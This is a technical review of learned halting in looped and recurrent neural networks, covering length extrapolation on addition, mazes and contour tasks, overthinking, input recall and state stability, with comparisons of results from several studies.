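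That model was trained with much more supervision than PonderNet, though. Its training data included the correct arrangement after every move, and the loss required step $k$ to output the arrangement after $k$ moves. The stopping signal was also trained on labels, "no" before the last move and "yes" once the list was finished. PonderNet is given only the final answer and must learn from the prediction loss when it can safely stop. The *PAR* result shows that a stopping signal can remain accurate at 16 times the training depth, at least when the training data specify what each step should do.

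### Adding numbers longer than those in training

The 34-digit adder is one of three networks that Ibrahimli and colleagues trained, on numbers of up to 10, 20 and 40 digits. All three have two attention heads, 128-dimensional states and no position information, so the input doesn't mark whether a digit is in the ones, tens or hundreds place.

The numbers appear in reverse, with the ones digit first. The sum 478 + 356 = 834 becomes 874+653=438. The network writes its answer one digit at a time from the left, so it starts with the ones digit, as a person does on paper. The task is easier this way than in ordinary notation, where the network would have to write the leading digit before working out the carries that affect it.

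| Longest numbers in training | Over 99% exact up to | Training cap | Test cap | Prior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 13 digits | 50 steps | 60 steps | 2 steps |
| 20 digits | 34 digits | 40 steps | 120 steps | 4 steps |
| 40 digits | 72 digits | 55 steps | 200 steps | 8 steps |

The test covered every combination of lengths for the two numbers. Ibrahimli and colleagues grouped the sums by the length of the longer number, and the second column gives the last length before a group's average accuracy fell to 99% or below. A sum counted as correct only if every answer digit was right. The scoring did not check where the network ended its answer, so the figures measure addition and not the ability to recognize a finished answer. Each row describes one trained network, although Ibrahimli and colleagues trained three for each range. In all three ranges, accuracy on numbers up to ten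 digits longer than those in the training data rose during training.

The 40-digit network, which trained on the longest numbers, also extrapolated furthest relative to its training length, reaching 1.8 times that length. The 10-digit network extrapolated least, reaching 1.3 times. Training length may not be the only reason, because the 40-digit network also had a longer prior and trained for 150,000 iterations instead of 80,000. The cap on steps during training doesn't explain the difference, since the 10-digit network had five steps available per digit and the 40-digit network had fewer than one and a half.

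### Halt steps compared with the training cap

In all three networks the halt step kept rising beyond the training lengths, roughly in proportion to the length of the answer. Ibrahimli and colleagues report it only in plots, whose scales run to about 40 steps for the 10-digit network, 60 for the 20-digit network and 140 for the 40-digit network. The longest answers plotted have about 30, 60 and 100 digits, well past the lengths at which each network is reliable. A straight line drawn up to these endpoints gives a rough estimate of the halt step at the limit of each network's reliable range.

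| Longest numbers in training | Longest reliable answer | Estimated halt step | Training cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 14 digits | about 20 | 50 |
| 20 digits | 35 digits | 35 to 40 | 40 |
| 40 digits | 73 digits | about 100 | 55 |

(The answers can be one digit longer than the numbers because of a final carry.)

If these estimates are about right, only the 40-digit network clearly ran past its training cap while still getting nearly every sum right, and it passed the cap by a wide margin. By the same estimates, the 10-digit network ran longer than on its training sums but stayed far below its cap. The 20-digit network came close to the most steps it had ever run, reaching depths where it rarely stopped in training.

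During these long runs, the hazard from the 40-digit network's halting unit also stayed close to zero, even for dozens of steps past the training cap. Under the stopping threshold of 0.2, a digit can reach step 100 only if its first 99 hazards average less than about 0.23%.

The step caps used in testing probably don't explain why accuracy eventually falls. Even on the longest sums in the plots, where the networks make many mistakes, the average halt steps stay well below the caps of 60, 120 and 200. The networks still run longer on these sums, but the additional steps no longer produce the right answer.

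### The computation frontier

To see what the steps accomplish, Ibrahimli and colleagues examined the state just before each answer digit after every step. At first, the correct digit has a low probability. Then, within a few steps, its probability rises sharply. This happens later for digits further along in the answer. They call the moving boundary between unreadable and readable digits the *computation frontier*, and describe it with a roughly straight line:

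$$\tau(k) \approx \alpha k + \beta_0,$$

where $\tau(k)$ is the step at which answer digit $k$ becomes readable and $k = 0$ is the ones digit. (This $\tau$ has nothing to do with ACT's time penalty.)

As an invented illustration, the frontier in the 478 + 356 example might start at step 3 and advance one digit per step. The ones digit, 4, would then become readable at step 3, the tens digit, 3, at step 4, and the hundreds digit, 8, at step 5. At the same rate, the 34th digit from the right in the sum of two 34-digit numbers would become readable at step 36. A rule that stopped every digit at step 23, which is enough for the 21-digit answers in training, would get the first 21 digits right and the later ones wrong.

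The halting probability for each digit rises shortly after that digit becomes readable. This suggests that the halting unit responds to something in the state that changes when a digit is finished, because a unit that responded only to elapsed time would tend to stop all digits at about the same step. The pattern continues past the 20 digits used in training, which would explain why the network runs longer on longer sums.

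Carries need not make later digits take longer, because the network has access to the answer digits it has already written and never has to check more than one column back. Before it writes the hundreds digit of 834, for example, it can check the tens column, where 7 + 5 is at least 10, so there must be a carry. A column that adds up to 8 or less can't produce one. If a column adds up to 9, the network can check the answer digit, which is 0 if a carry came in and passed on, and 9 if none did.

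The extra steps are more likely needed to find the right column. Without position labels, the network has to locate the 30th digit of each number in a long string of digits, and a block that moves along a fixed distance per step needs more steps to reach later digits. Two results in the paper fit this explanation. The network was about as accurate on sums with long chains of carries as on other sums until close to the point where it failed. Ibrahimli and colleagues also cite earlier work on transformers without learned halting, in which digits of the same place value shared a position label. Trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, those models got more than 95% of sums right at up to 200 digits. When labels show which digits belong together, addition apparently doesn't require more steps as the numbers get longer.

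Ibrahimli and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict an answer digit's position from the network's state. Classifiers trained separately for each step worked only around the steps when the network was computing that digit. A single classifier for all steps failed, so the network doesn't seem to store a digit's position in one fixed form. The state also changed most near the frontier. All this evidence is correlational. Ibrahimli and colleagues note that showing the frontier is necessary would require intervening on the network, for example by changing its state partway through a run and checking whether the later digits and halt steps shift accordingly.

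### The network that always runs 40 steps

For comparison, Ibrahimli and colleagues trained a version of the 20-digit network that always takes 40 steps, with no halting unit or PonderNet loss. It learned to add numbers of up to 20 digits, but on numbers of 21 to 30 digits it was far less accurate than the halting networks. They conclude that learned halting contributes to extrapolation in this setup.

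Within the training range, this matches Fojo and colleagues' finding that a network with a fixed number of steps can solve Graves's tasks without a halting unit. The difference appears only on longer sums and has several possible causes.

One possible explanation is that the network that always runs 40 steps needs more of them for longer sums. Its training doesn't reward finishing a shorter sum early, so it may spread the 21 digits of its longest training answers over all 40 steps. At that rate, about one digit every two steps, a 31-digit answer would take about 59 steps, although the halting network probably needs only 30 to 35 for a 30-digit sum. Running the fixed-step network for 60 steps or more would test this.

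PonderNet's loss is another possible cause. It covers the answers at many steps, so it rewards the network for finishing each digit early and keeping it correct afterwards. This may produce a more regular frontier even if the halting unit is not used at test time. One could separate the two effects by training a network without a halting unit and giving the loss at each step a fixed weight, as *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* did for other tasks. If that network extrapolated as well as the halting networks when given enough steps, the benefit would come from training the intermediate answers rather than from learning when to stop.

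The comparison also uses only one run of the fixed network and three of the halting network. Training runs on addition can differ considerably. Kuo and colleagues found that with PonderNet-style halting on binary sums, the outcome depended on the order of the training data.

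## Step counts on larger mazes and longer contours

A network without a halting unit can also solve harder problems if researchers run it for more steps at test time. They did this on mazes before trying learned halting there, and many still do.

### Steps chosen by hand

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent networks on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 cells and tested them on 10,000 mazes of 13×13. The network receives the maze as an image and marks the pixels on the shortest path from start to goal. A maze counts as solved only if every pixel is right. Networks trained with 20 steps solved about half of the larger mazes in 20 steps and over 70% in 25.

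The experimenters supplied those five steps. They ran the networks for various numbers of steps and took the answer from the step where the network's confidence was highest. This method picks a step within a run, but someone still has to choose how long the run lasts, and the run has to finish before the steps can be compared. Extra steps can also make the answer worse. In one of their examples, a network trained with 6 steps had the right path at steps 7 and 8 but lost a few pixels of it at step 9. Schwarzschild and colleagues left it to future work to build networks that can detect when to stop.

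Larger mazes probably need more steps because of how these networks find the path. The Alignment Forum post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a similar network trained on 9×9 mazes and then applied to a 33×33 maze. If the network fills dead ends a limited distance per step, the path stands out only once the longest dead end is full.

*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) measured when each pixel's answer stopped changing in a publicly available maze network, which was trained on 9×9 mazes with 30 steps. The last change came at step 6.2 on average in 9×9 mazes and at step 19.7 in 33×33 mazes. The step count therefore grew roughly with the side of the maze (3.7 times as long) and much less than the number of cells (13 times as many). A stopping rule would have to allow more steps than these averages, because a maze isn't solved until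 its last pixel is right. The network had all 32 of the 9×9 test mazes right only from step 25 on.

Researchers still commonly set the number of steps by hand. Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026) propose a new training method for such networks in *DART*, but they raise the number of steps by hand and do not train a halting unit. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (2026) also runs its maze networks to a set depth. These networks solve every test maze at the last step, at sizes up to 99×99, if the start cell has only one exit, as in the training mazes. A recurrent block can evidently keep working on mazes far larger than those it trained on.

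### Contours and mazes with learned halting

In *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* (2023), Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues replaced the hand-set number of steps with ACT and tested it on two visual tasks.

In PathFinder, the contour task, each image contains two long dashed curves, some shorter distractors and two disks. The network has to tell whether the disks lie at the two ends of the same curve. Training used curves of 9, 14 and 18 segments, and the harder test images had curves of 21 and 24. The training images all measure 160 by 160 pixels, so a longer curve makes the problem harder without enlarging the image. Extra nonzero elements in Graves's parity task similarly make the problem harder without enlarging the input.

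The maze task comes from Schwarzschild and colleagues. The networks trained on 9×9 and 15×15 mazes and were tested on harder 19×19 and 25×25 mazes. In this task, the images grow with the mazes, from 24 pixels a side to 56. Veerabadran and colleagues mixed several difficulties in training so that the networks would not learn to take the same number of steps on every image.

Their halting unit produces one score per step for the whole image. A small convolution scores each location in the state, and the sigmoid of the highest score is added to ACT's running total. The time penalty and the weighted average work as in Graves's version.

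Taking the highest score across the image could shorten runs on large mazes. A 25×25 maze covers more than twice as many pixels as a 15×15 maze, so a high score is more likely to occur somewhere by chance and bring the run closer to its end. If larger mazes still get more steps, the state must be keeping the scores low across the whole image.

The two networks that learned both tasks with ACT have gates, which control how much of the old state is kept at each step. ConvGRU is a convolutional version of a standard gated network. Veerabadran and colleagues based the other, LocRNN, on a model of how the primate visual cortex traces contours. LocRNN adds a second population of units that influences the state but does not feed the readout. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with chance at 50% for contours and 0% for mazes.

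| Network | Contours, training lengths | 21 segments | 24 segments | Mazes, training sizes | 19×19 | 25×25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocRNN with ACT | 97.1 | 92.9 | 85.8 | 98.4 | 86.8 | 50.0 |
| ConvGRU with ACT | 95.3 | 82.6 | 74.1 | 98.4 | 75.1 | 46.9 |
| Weight-tied ResNet with ACT | 49.4 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| hConvGRU, fixed steps | 89.7 | 64.2 | 58.4 | 99.7 | 16.2 | 5.3 |
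| hConvGRU, stops when the state settles | 89.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 99.5 | 50.3 | 21.4 |

LocRNN's 50.0% on the largest mazes is well above chance, because a maze counts as correct only if every pixel is right. Its lead over ConvGRU is fairly clear on contours but not on mazes. ConvGRU's result on 19×19 mazes has a standard error of 12 percentage points, and on 25×25 mazes the two networks differ by less than one standard error.

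The weight-tied ResNet, which repeats an ordinary block of convolutions without gates, learned neither task, even at the training difficulties. Veerabadran and colleagues take this as evidence that gating matters. But the networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues were also weight-tied ResNets without gates, and they learned 9×9 mazes well enough to solve many 13×13 ones. Those networks trained with a fixed number of steps, on one maze size, and for 200 passes through the data instead of 50. So the failure could come from the missing gates or from the training setup, including ACT.

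It is also hard to tell from the table how much learned halting contributed to the success of LocRNN and ConvGRU. The fixed-step network in the table, hConvGRU, has a different recurrent block, so its drop to 16.2% on 19×19 mazes could be due to the block, the fixed number of steps, or both.

### Halt steps and the length of the route

Curves of 9 segments typically took 4 to 6 steps. On curves of 21 and 24 segments, LocRNN mostly took 9 steps and ConvGRU took up to 7.

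LocRNN thus takes about four more steps when the curve is 15 segments longer. In pictures of its state, activity spreads along the curve from both disks, and the answer seems to depend on whether the two fronts meet. At about four segments per step in total, each front would advance about two segments per step. If so, a longer curve delays the meeting, and the halting unit's scores have to stay low until then.

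LocRNN's typical step count was the same for curves of 21 and 24 segments, although its accuracy was seven points lower on the longer ones. The equal counts are only weak evidence that the halt step had begun to level off, because at four segments per step, three more segments would add less than one step.

For each maze in the harder test sets, Veerabadran and colleagues compared the halt step with the length of the correct route in pixels. The two were strongly correlated in both networks. This comparison is more informative than an average for each maze size, because a 25×25 maze can have its goal close to its start. If the halt step rises with route length among mazes of the same size, the halting unit can't be responding only to image size.

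The reported correlation doesn't quite establish this. Larger mazes tend to have longer routes, so if the comparison pools 19×19 and 25×25 mazes, a unit that responded only to image size would also produce some correlation. Calculating the correlation separately for each size would settle whether image size explains it. Route length may also be an imperfect measure of how much work the network has to do. A network that fills dead ends could finish a long route quickly if all the side branches were short.

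LocRNN took more steps on longer routes but still got half of the 25×25 mazes wrong, so the correlation between step count and route length doesn't explain its errors. Forcing it to halt at later steps would show whether it had stopped too soon.

### Did the networks run beyond their training depth?

Veerabadran and colleagues trained their contour networks with a cap of 12 steps, and the networks halted at about 9 on the hardest curves. That is more steps than the networks usually took in training but below the cap, so the researchers' claim that their networks went well beyond the number of steps used in training is true of contours only in a limited sense.

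The networks probably also ran only slightly past their usual number of steps. If LocRNN's halt step grows steadily from about 5 at 9 segments to 9 at 24 segments, the 18-segment curves in the training data would have taken 7 or 8 steps, and the harder curves would have added only one or two. Those extra steps still test the network, since few runs in training may have lasted that long.

The available numbers don't settle the question for mazes. Veerabadran and colleagues report that the networks took more steps on the longer test mazes than on the shorter training mazes, so the halting unit responded to difficulty. They do not report the training cap for mazes, only that the test cap was at least as high. *Comparing human and machine visual perception* (Veerabadran, 2024), a dissertation that includes the same study, also gives 12 steps for contours and no figure for mazes.

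The cap may have been higher than 12 for the maze networks. Each maze cell is two pixels wide, and the networks' filters reach two pixels in each direction, so information travels about one cell per step. A network that traced the route from both ends could cover about 24 cells in 12 steps, but routes in a 15×15 maze can be much longer. Unless the cap is known, it is impossible to tell whether any maze run used more steps than the block ever had in training.

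### Stopping when the state settles

Veerabadran and colleagues also tried a stopping rule with no learned part. They stopped hConvGRU, another gated network, once the average change in its state from one step to the next fell below a tenth of the change between the first two states.

At the training difficulties, this rule did as well as a fixed number of steps. On larger mazes, it did much better, raising accuracy from 16.2% to 50.3% at 19×19 and from 5.3% to 21.4% at 25×25. On longer contours, it brought accuracy down to chance, while the same kind of network with fixed steps still got 64.2% right at 21 segments. (The fixed-step contour figures come from a single network, because two of the three training runs failed to converge.)

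Veerabadran and colleagues suggest two reasons for the stability rule's weakness. First, someone has to choose how small a change must be before the network stops. Early in a maze run, for example, the network may label every pixel as off the path for several steps in a row, and the rule could stop it there because the output is stable, though useless. Second, many recurrent networks never settle. Networks in which each step shrinks the distance between states settle reliably, but they are difficult to train on hard problems. A learned halting unit doesn't require the state to settle.

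Neither reason fully explains the results. The example of a stable but useless output comes from mazes, where the rule helped, and the rule depends on the state, not the output. A state that never settles would make the network run to its step cap. This could ruin the answer on longer contours, but the reported accuracies don't show whether the network ran too long or stopped too early. Halt steps for this rule would show which happened.

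The learned rule did better than the stability rule on all four harder test sets, but the two rules ran on different recurrent blocks. On 25×25 mazes, for instance, LocRNN scored 50.0% and hConvGRU scored 21.4%. These models differ both in their stopping rule and in what their blocks can compute. Applying both rules to the same trained block would separate the two effects.

### Later experiments on mazes and images

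No later study seems to have repeated this test of learned halting on larger mazes while reporting the training cap. Two papers from 2026 trained halting units on visual or maze tasks but tested them on problems no harder than their training data.

*RD-ViT* (2026) uses ACT in a looped transformer that outlines heart structures in medical images. Each patch of the image has its own halt step. Patches on the boundary between two structures took 3 to 4 steps, while uniform regions took 1 to 2. The average fell from about 2.6 to 1.4 steps during training as accuracy improved. Like LocRNN, RD-ViT adjusts its step count to difficulty, but it does so within a single image.

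*Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) trained a halting unit on mazes and found that it stopped after an average of 1.41 long steps. Each long step has 144 rounds in which neighboring parts of the maze exchange information, so the average run lasted about 200 rounds. The paper's accuracy of 99.90% comes from runs of exactly 256 long steps, about 180 times the halting unit's average, so it is weak evidence of how well the network does when it stops by itself.

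Step counts also rise with maze size in *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Cyclic Diffusion Search* (2025). That method searches for a solution with a diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise. Its step counts therefore measure the length of a search and aren't directly comparable with LocRNN's.

*AdaLoop* (2026) is closer to the stability rule. It repeats part of the image-processing network in a model that answers questions about pictures, and stops once the answer is stable. With a cap of 3 steps in both training and testing, the average halt step rose with difficulty in all three models tested, although neither the models nor the rule received difficulty labels. When the models were run past step 3, average accuracy stayed roughly flat in two of them and declined more in the other. Some problems, including one that required tracing a path, were first answered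 correctly at step 4, which the stopping rule could not reach under the cap, and stayed correct through step 6.

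## When extra steps do not produce right answers

Extra steps help on a harder problem only if the halting unit keeps the run going and the block keeps computing something useful. Training can produce either ability without the other. The maze networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues had a block that worked at new depths, but no halting unit to extend the run. The networks of Moosa and colleagues take more steps on larger problems, but their answers are mostly wrong at sizes missing from the training data.

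### More steps at unfamiliar sizes

Moosa and colleagues call their design ANIRA. One ordinary transformer layer encodes the text, a shared block then runs up to $D$ times, and a last layer predicts the next token. ANIRA-E (for "early") sets each token's depth in advance, while ANIRA-O (for "online") determines after every step whether to stop. Both versions use the same layers and the same loss, which includes a penalty on longer runs. Once a token stops, its state stays fixed, and tokens still running can attend to it.

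| Task | What the network has to do | Sizes in training | Cap $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | Evaluate an expression such as + × 3 9 4, which means (3 × 9) + 4, and give the remainder after division by 23 | 3 to 16 operators | 14 |
| Dependencies | List every node of a graph that a given node depends on, in a set order | 3 to 30 nodes | 6 |
| Successors | Follow a shuffled ring of nodes for a given number of links | Up to 4 links | 6 |
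| CLRS-Text | Solve 23 textbook problems, such as sorting and shortest paths | A few sizes per problem | 6 |

On the first three tasks, the average number of steps rose with the size of the problem in both versions, although no label told the networks which problems were hard. Accuracy was 94.3% on modular arithmetic and 100% on dependencies, and ANIRA-O generally needed fewer steps than ANIRA-E. On an artificial language, both versions also tended to spend more steps on tokens that cost a parser more work. (On school word problems, harder versions got no extra steps.)

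CLRS-Text leaves gaps between its training sizes, so it also tests the networks on input sizes absent from training. On every problem, the number of steps still rose with input size, but accuracy fell sharply, even at sizes between two training sizes.

A shortage of steps is unlikely to explain the failures at in-between sizes. If a network trained on lists of 16 and 20 numbers, but not 18, can sort 20 numbers within the step cap, the same cap should allow enough steps to sort 18. Moosa and colleagues conclude that the networks learned solutions specific to each size. Forcing the networks to exit at each step on the unseen sizes would test this directly. If the conclusion is correct, no step should give the right answer.

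The rise in steps was also small on some problems. For sorting, the plotted averages stay between roughly 2.4 and 3 steps as the lists grow from 4 to more than 30 numbers. An increase of 0.6 could mean that 60% of the answer tokens got one more step. For finding the longest sequence that two strings share, the averages range from about 1.3 to 1.7. For string matching, the change is larger, from about 2 to 5. The networks respond to input size, but in most cases they don't run one step per list element.

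The training method may have encouraged the network to learn a separate solution for each list length. CLRS-Text normally includes traces, which record what an algorithm does at each stage. Moosa and colleagues removed them so that the network would work out the answer internally. The network saw only an unsorted list and its sorted version, and nothing in the data favored a repeatable procedure over length-specific solutions. The model in *PAR*, by contrast, learned from the correct arrangement after every move and still worked on lists 16 times longer. The ANIRA result is evidence about training on final answers, and networks trained with traces might do better.

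Moosa and colleagues also tested arithmetic expressions with up to about 30 operators, compared with up to 16 in training. They compared the two ANIRA versions with a looped network that always runs the same number of steps and with an ordinary transformer. All four models were nearly perfect up to 16 operators and much worse beyond that. ANIRA-O declined more slowly than the others, but its accuracy was still low. The cap of 14 steps may have lowered accuracy on these longer expressions, although it could not have done so at the in-between sizes.

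### What the two versions respond to

Moosa and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the dependency task to find out what determines the number of steps. The network writes the answer one node at a time, in the order a depth-first search would finish them. The regression predicts the expected number of steps for each node, comparing only graphs of the same size. Each coefficient in the table is the change in that number when the feature increases by one.

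| Feature of the node | ANIRA-E | ANIRA-O |
|---|---|---|
| Answer nodes that directly depend on it | +0.134 | +0.168 |
| How deep in the search it lies | −0.005 | +0.302 |
| Nodes ready to be written at that point | +0.047 | +0.171 |
| Nodes that become ready once it is written | −0.079 | −0.286 |

The first feature describes the graph, and the other three describe the progress of the search. ANIRA-E's step counts vary mostly with the graph. Graph size also accounts for 28% of their variation, compared with 5% for ANIRA-O. ANIRA-O's step counts vary with the number of dependent nodes at least as strongly as ANIRA-E's do, but they also vary with the progress of the search. This fits the argument that a stepwise halting unit can use information that doesn't exist before the run starts.

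A halting unit that follows the progress of a computation is useful only if the computation is right. On CLRS-Text, ANIRA-O failed at unseen sizes just as ANIRA-E did. The regression covers only graphs of 3 to 30 nodes, all sizes seen in training, so it doesn't show whether ANIRA-O's halting unit would still follow the search on a larger graph.

Accuracy on input sizes seen in training is a poor guide to what the block has learned. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) trained 64 looped transformers on two tasks until all had perfect accuracy within the training range. On longer inputs, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%. Even among networks that differed only in their random seed, it ranged from 10% to 95%.

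### Overthinking and feeding the input back in

A block that has learned a repeatable procedure can still ruin its answer if it runs for too long. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) named this failure overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. Earlier maze networks by their co-author Schwarzschild received the maze only once, before the first step. The state then had to hold both the maze and the partial solution, and any damage to the stored maze was permanent.

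Bansal and colleagues made two changes. The first, which they call recall, attaches the original input to the state at every step. The second is to train the network by running it for a random number of steps without learning from them, then requiring it to reach the solution within a further random number of steps. The network therefore has to make progress from whatever state it is in, and it cannot learn a special operation for a particular step, such as step 5.

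During training, the networks ran for at most 30 steps. One task was prefix sums, in which the network gives the parity of every initial part of a bit string. After training on 32-bit strings, networks with both recall and the new training method solved 97% of 512-bit strings in about 200 steps. Networks with recall but not the new training method needed about twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy. Networks without recall solved at most a handful of the strings.

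Networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes with both changes and 83% with recall alone. Without recall, they failed completely. The best networks also solved 74% of 201×201 mazes, and Bansal and colleagues show one solving an 801×801 maze in 20,000 steps.

With recall, the network's answer continues to depend on the input. Bansal and colleagues ran a network on one maze for 50 steps, then switched the input to a different maze. The network with recall replaced the old path with the correct one for the new maze. It also recovered when they erased its state after it had solved a maze. Extra steps do little harm to such a network because its state settles at the solution and returns there after a disturbance. Bansal and colleagues therefore argue that it needs no stopping rule and can simply be run for a very long time.

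They also tried a loss that penalizes long runs by giving later steps more weight. In preliminary tests, these networks solved 72% of the 512-bit strings and 94% of the 33×33 mazes, but none of the 59×59 mazes. The networks had no halting unit for the penalty to train to stop early, so the penalty must have changed what the block learned. ACT and PonderNet use different penalties, but these also affect the block's weights during training and could have a similar side effect.

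Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, gives a mathematical reason why recall matters for states that settle. Without recall, each new state depends only on the previous one. For almost any choice of weights, such a network can come to rest only at isolated points determined by the weights, so the input can only influence which of these points the network reaches. With recall, the resting point itself can vary with the input.

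In Labovich's experiments, every network without recall scored 0% on 512-bit prefix sums after training on 32 bits, but some of these networks got answers right on chess and sudoku. Labovich attributes the difference to length, since a longer string changes the size of the state and its set of resting points, while a chessboard or sudoku grid is always the same size.

This argument applies to networks that run until they settle. A network with a halting unit can output its answer while its state is still changing, which may be why Ibrahimli and colleagues' 34-digit adder did not need recall.

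### Longer chains of facts

Kohli and colleagues observed overthinking on a task where recall did not prevent it. They trained networks on invented facts about 200 entities and 10 relations, in which each relation links every entity to exactly one other. A question gives a starting entity and a list of relations, and the network has to name the entity reached by following those relations in order. The question doesn't contain the facts, so the network has to retrieve them from its weights.

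Training began with single facts and two-hop chains. Whenever a network reached 95% accuracy on new questions of the current length, Kohli and colleagues added chains one hop longer. The network with randomly varied step counts needed over 1.3 million weight updates to learn chains of up to four hops, but then very few more to learn chains of up to 19. It had apparently learned a reusable rule, whereas the ANIRA networks seem not to have learned one on CLRS-Text.

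In this setup, a network trained with 8 steps learned chains of up to 16 hops. With more steps at test time, it handled chains of up to 24 hops. A network trained with a random number of steps between 2 and 8 learned even longer chains. But on chains longer than those it was trained on, running it for more than 15 steps did not improve its results.

To see why, Kohli and colleagues measured the margin, which is the score of the correct entity minus the score of its strongest competitor. The answer is right when the margin is above zero. In every network they plotted, the margin rose to a peak and then declined as the network ran more steps. Longer chains had lower peaks. To use invented numbers, a short chain might peak at a margin of 8 and stay above zero for many more steps, while a long one might only reach 1 and soon drop below zero. Harder questions therefore leave a halting unit fewer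 steps at which it can stop with the right answer, and on a hard enough question the margin never rises above zero.

The analysis of graph connectivity by Yang and colleagues has a similar limit. Their proof guarantees a right answer for a range of step counts. Harder graphs raise the minimum, while the maximum depends largely on the bias left by training. When a graph is hard enough, the minimum exceeds the maximum, and the proof no longer guarantees a right answer at any step count.

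Kohli and colleagues report that feeding the input back in at every step did not solve the problem on their task, but they don't explain why. This may be because a network can check a path against the maze pixel by pixel, but can check the end of a chain of facts only by following the whole chain again.

The results also depended on chance. In a side experiment, Kohli and colleagues used a more common way of setting the initial weights and trained five networks with 5 steps each, changing only the random seed. Extra steps neither helped nor harmed one network. Another solved longer chains and remained stable. The other three improved by varying amounts, then got worse as they ran longer.

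In an earlier version of the experiment, networks appeared to extrapolate far better. Networks trained on chains of up to 40 hops did well on chains of 80, including one trained with only 4 steps. Kohli and colleagues then replaced parts of a network's state with parts from its run on another question, and found that the answer depended mainly on the last few relations in the list. In that data, the last few relations nearly determined where the chain ended. A network with a halting unit trained on it could have stopped at the same step for 20 hops and for 80 and answered both correctly. Kohli and colleagues removed the shortcut by making each relation lead from different starting points to different entities.

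### States that settle and states that keep moving

A solved maze stays solved. Once the network has drawn the path, the best thing for the next step to do is to leave it alone, so a state that settles is ideal. Rule 30, the cellular automaton that Kavuncu and Hafez used, works differently. A cell's new value is 1 if either its left neighbor is 1 or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbor is 1, but not if both conditions hold. Here are the first updates of a row of seven cells whose ends join to form a ring:

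| Updates | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0001000 |
| 1 | 0011100 |
| 2 | 0110010 |
| 3 | 1101111 |

Kavuncu and Hafez point out that a network whose state settles has failed on this task. If the correct answer is the row after two updates, a network that performs one update per step has the right answer at step 2 and a wrong one at step 3. If its state settled at step 2, it could never produce the row after three updates.

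Recall helps little here because the next row depends on the current row, not the first one. Small errors must shrink while the state keeps changing. Kavuncu and Hafez achieved this by adding a decay that keeps only 90% of the old state at each step. Of the 30 networks that remained almost perfectly accurate at 60 steps, 29 still got more than half of the rows completely right at step 1,000.

One of the successful designs borrowed its scaling from *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), which developed the scaling for networks that stop when their state settles. The design keeps only about 14% of the old state per step. When Kavuncu and Hafez trained it on Rule 30, it kept updating the row correctly in every run. The same method of controlling errors can therefore work whether the state settles or keeps changing, and which of these the network learns depends on its training task.

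The two kinds of computation also recover from damage differently. Kavuncu and Hafez disturbed the state at step 6 strongly enough to produce wrong cells in later rows. Under Rule 30, a wrong row never turns back into the right one, so the best a network can do is keep applying the rule correctly to the wrong row. In the six reliable families with decay, between 52% and 94% of the damaged runs resumed applying the rule correctly. In the three families with neither decay nor a separate memory, at most 10% did. The maze networks of Bansal and colleagues could recover the correct answer because the maze was still available as input.

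If the state settles on a maze, a halting unit that stops late takes extra time but doesn't change the answer. With Rule 30, the unit has to stop at one particular step, and the row doesn't show how many updates have already taken place, so the state would have to store that count and the number of updates requested. Kavuncu and Hafez avoided this problem by setting the number of steps themselves. The model in *PAR* learned to stop at the right step of a computation whose state keeps changing, but it had a list of moves to work through and labels that marked the end.

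A network's state can settle on a wrong answer. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* tried to tell good networks from bad ones by measuring how stable they were late in the run. In all 50 networks with enough solved examples to test, skipping a step left every one of those examples solved, regardless of how well the network did on longer inputs overall. The paper proves that measurements taken after a state stops changing carry no information about the steps that led to it.

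Extra steps can make a looped network less accurate. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that a small recursive network's accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles peaked at 62.2%, then fell to 58.1% after four times as much computation because later steps overwrote correct entries.

### Finished answers that other positions still need

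Many tasks require a network to preserve parts of its answer while it works on others. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* studies this with finite-state machines that have 4, 6 or 8 states. The network receives a table of the machine's rules and a list of 32 symbols, each of which moves the machine to a new state. It has to give the machine's state after each symbol. The answer for the first symbol appears at step 1, the second at step 2, and so on.

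Networks trained only on the last answer got it right every time at step 32, but their accuracy fell to 61% at step 33 and 22% at step 64. Recall, which gives the networks the input again at every step, didn't prevent this drop. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* made a small change to training, scoring the answer at one randomly chosen position in each example instead of always the last, and accuracy at step 64 rose to 99.8%. This is probably because an answer that appears at step 5 now sometimes has to be readable at step 32, so the network learns to keep it.

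Varying the number of steps during training helped too. An adapted version of Bansal and colleagues' training method did not help. Two of its three networks never learned the task properly, and the third fell to 27% by step 96. Networks trained with the same random step counts, but learning from all the steps, kept 97.9% of their answers at step 64. On this task at least, the benefit came from the random step counts.

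A position may still need updates after its answer becomes readable. Networks that halt each position separately, such as ANIRA, freeze a position's state once it stops. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* tested this in the network that kept its answers best, freezing each position at the step where its answer first appeared. Accuracy on the last answer dropped from 100% to 4.1%. The frozen positions' own answers could still be read correctly, but later positions depended on updates that the frozen ones no longer received. Freezing each position two steps later restored accuracy to 99.8%.

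The maze network that Bansal and colleagues released showed the same effect. It solved all 32 test mazes when it ran normally, but none when each pixel was frozen as soon as its answer was final. When the freezing was delayed by two steps, the network solved 28 mazes, and with a four-step delay it solved all 32. Even a halting unit that detected every right answer immediately would therefore stop these networks too soon.

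## Stopping too early, and how training can reduce it

A better stopping rule can fix premature halting when a later step gives the right answer. If no later step does, the problem is in the block, which has to change. Training can cause both problems at once, because the halting unit often influences which steps the block learns from.

### Telling premature halting from inability

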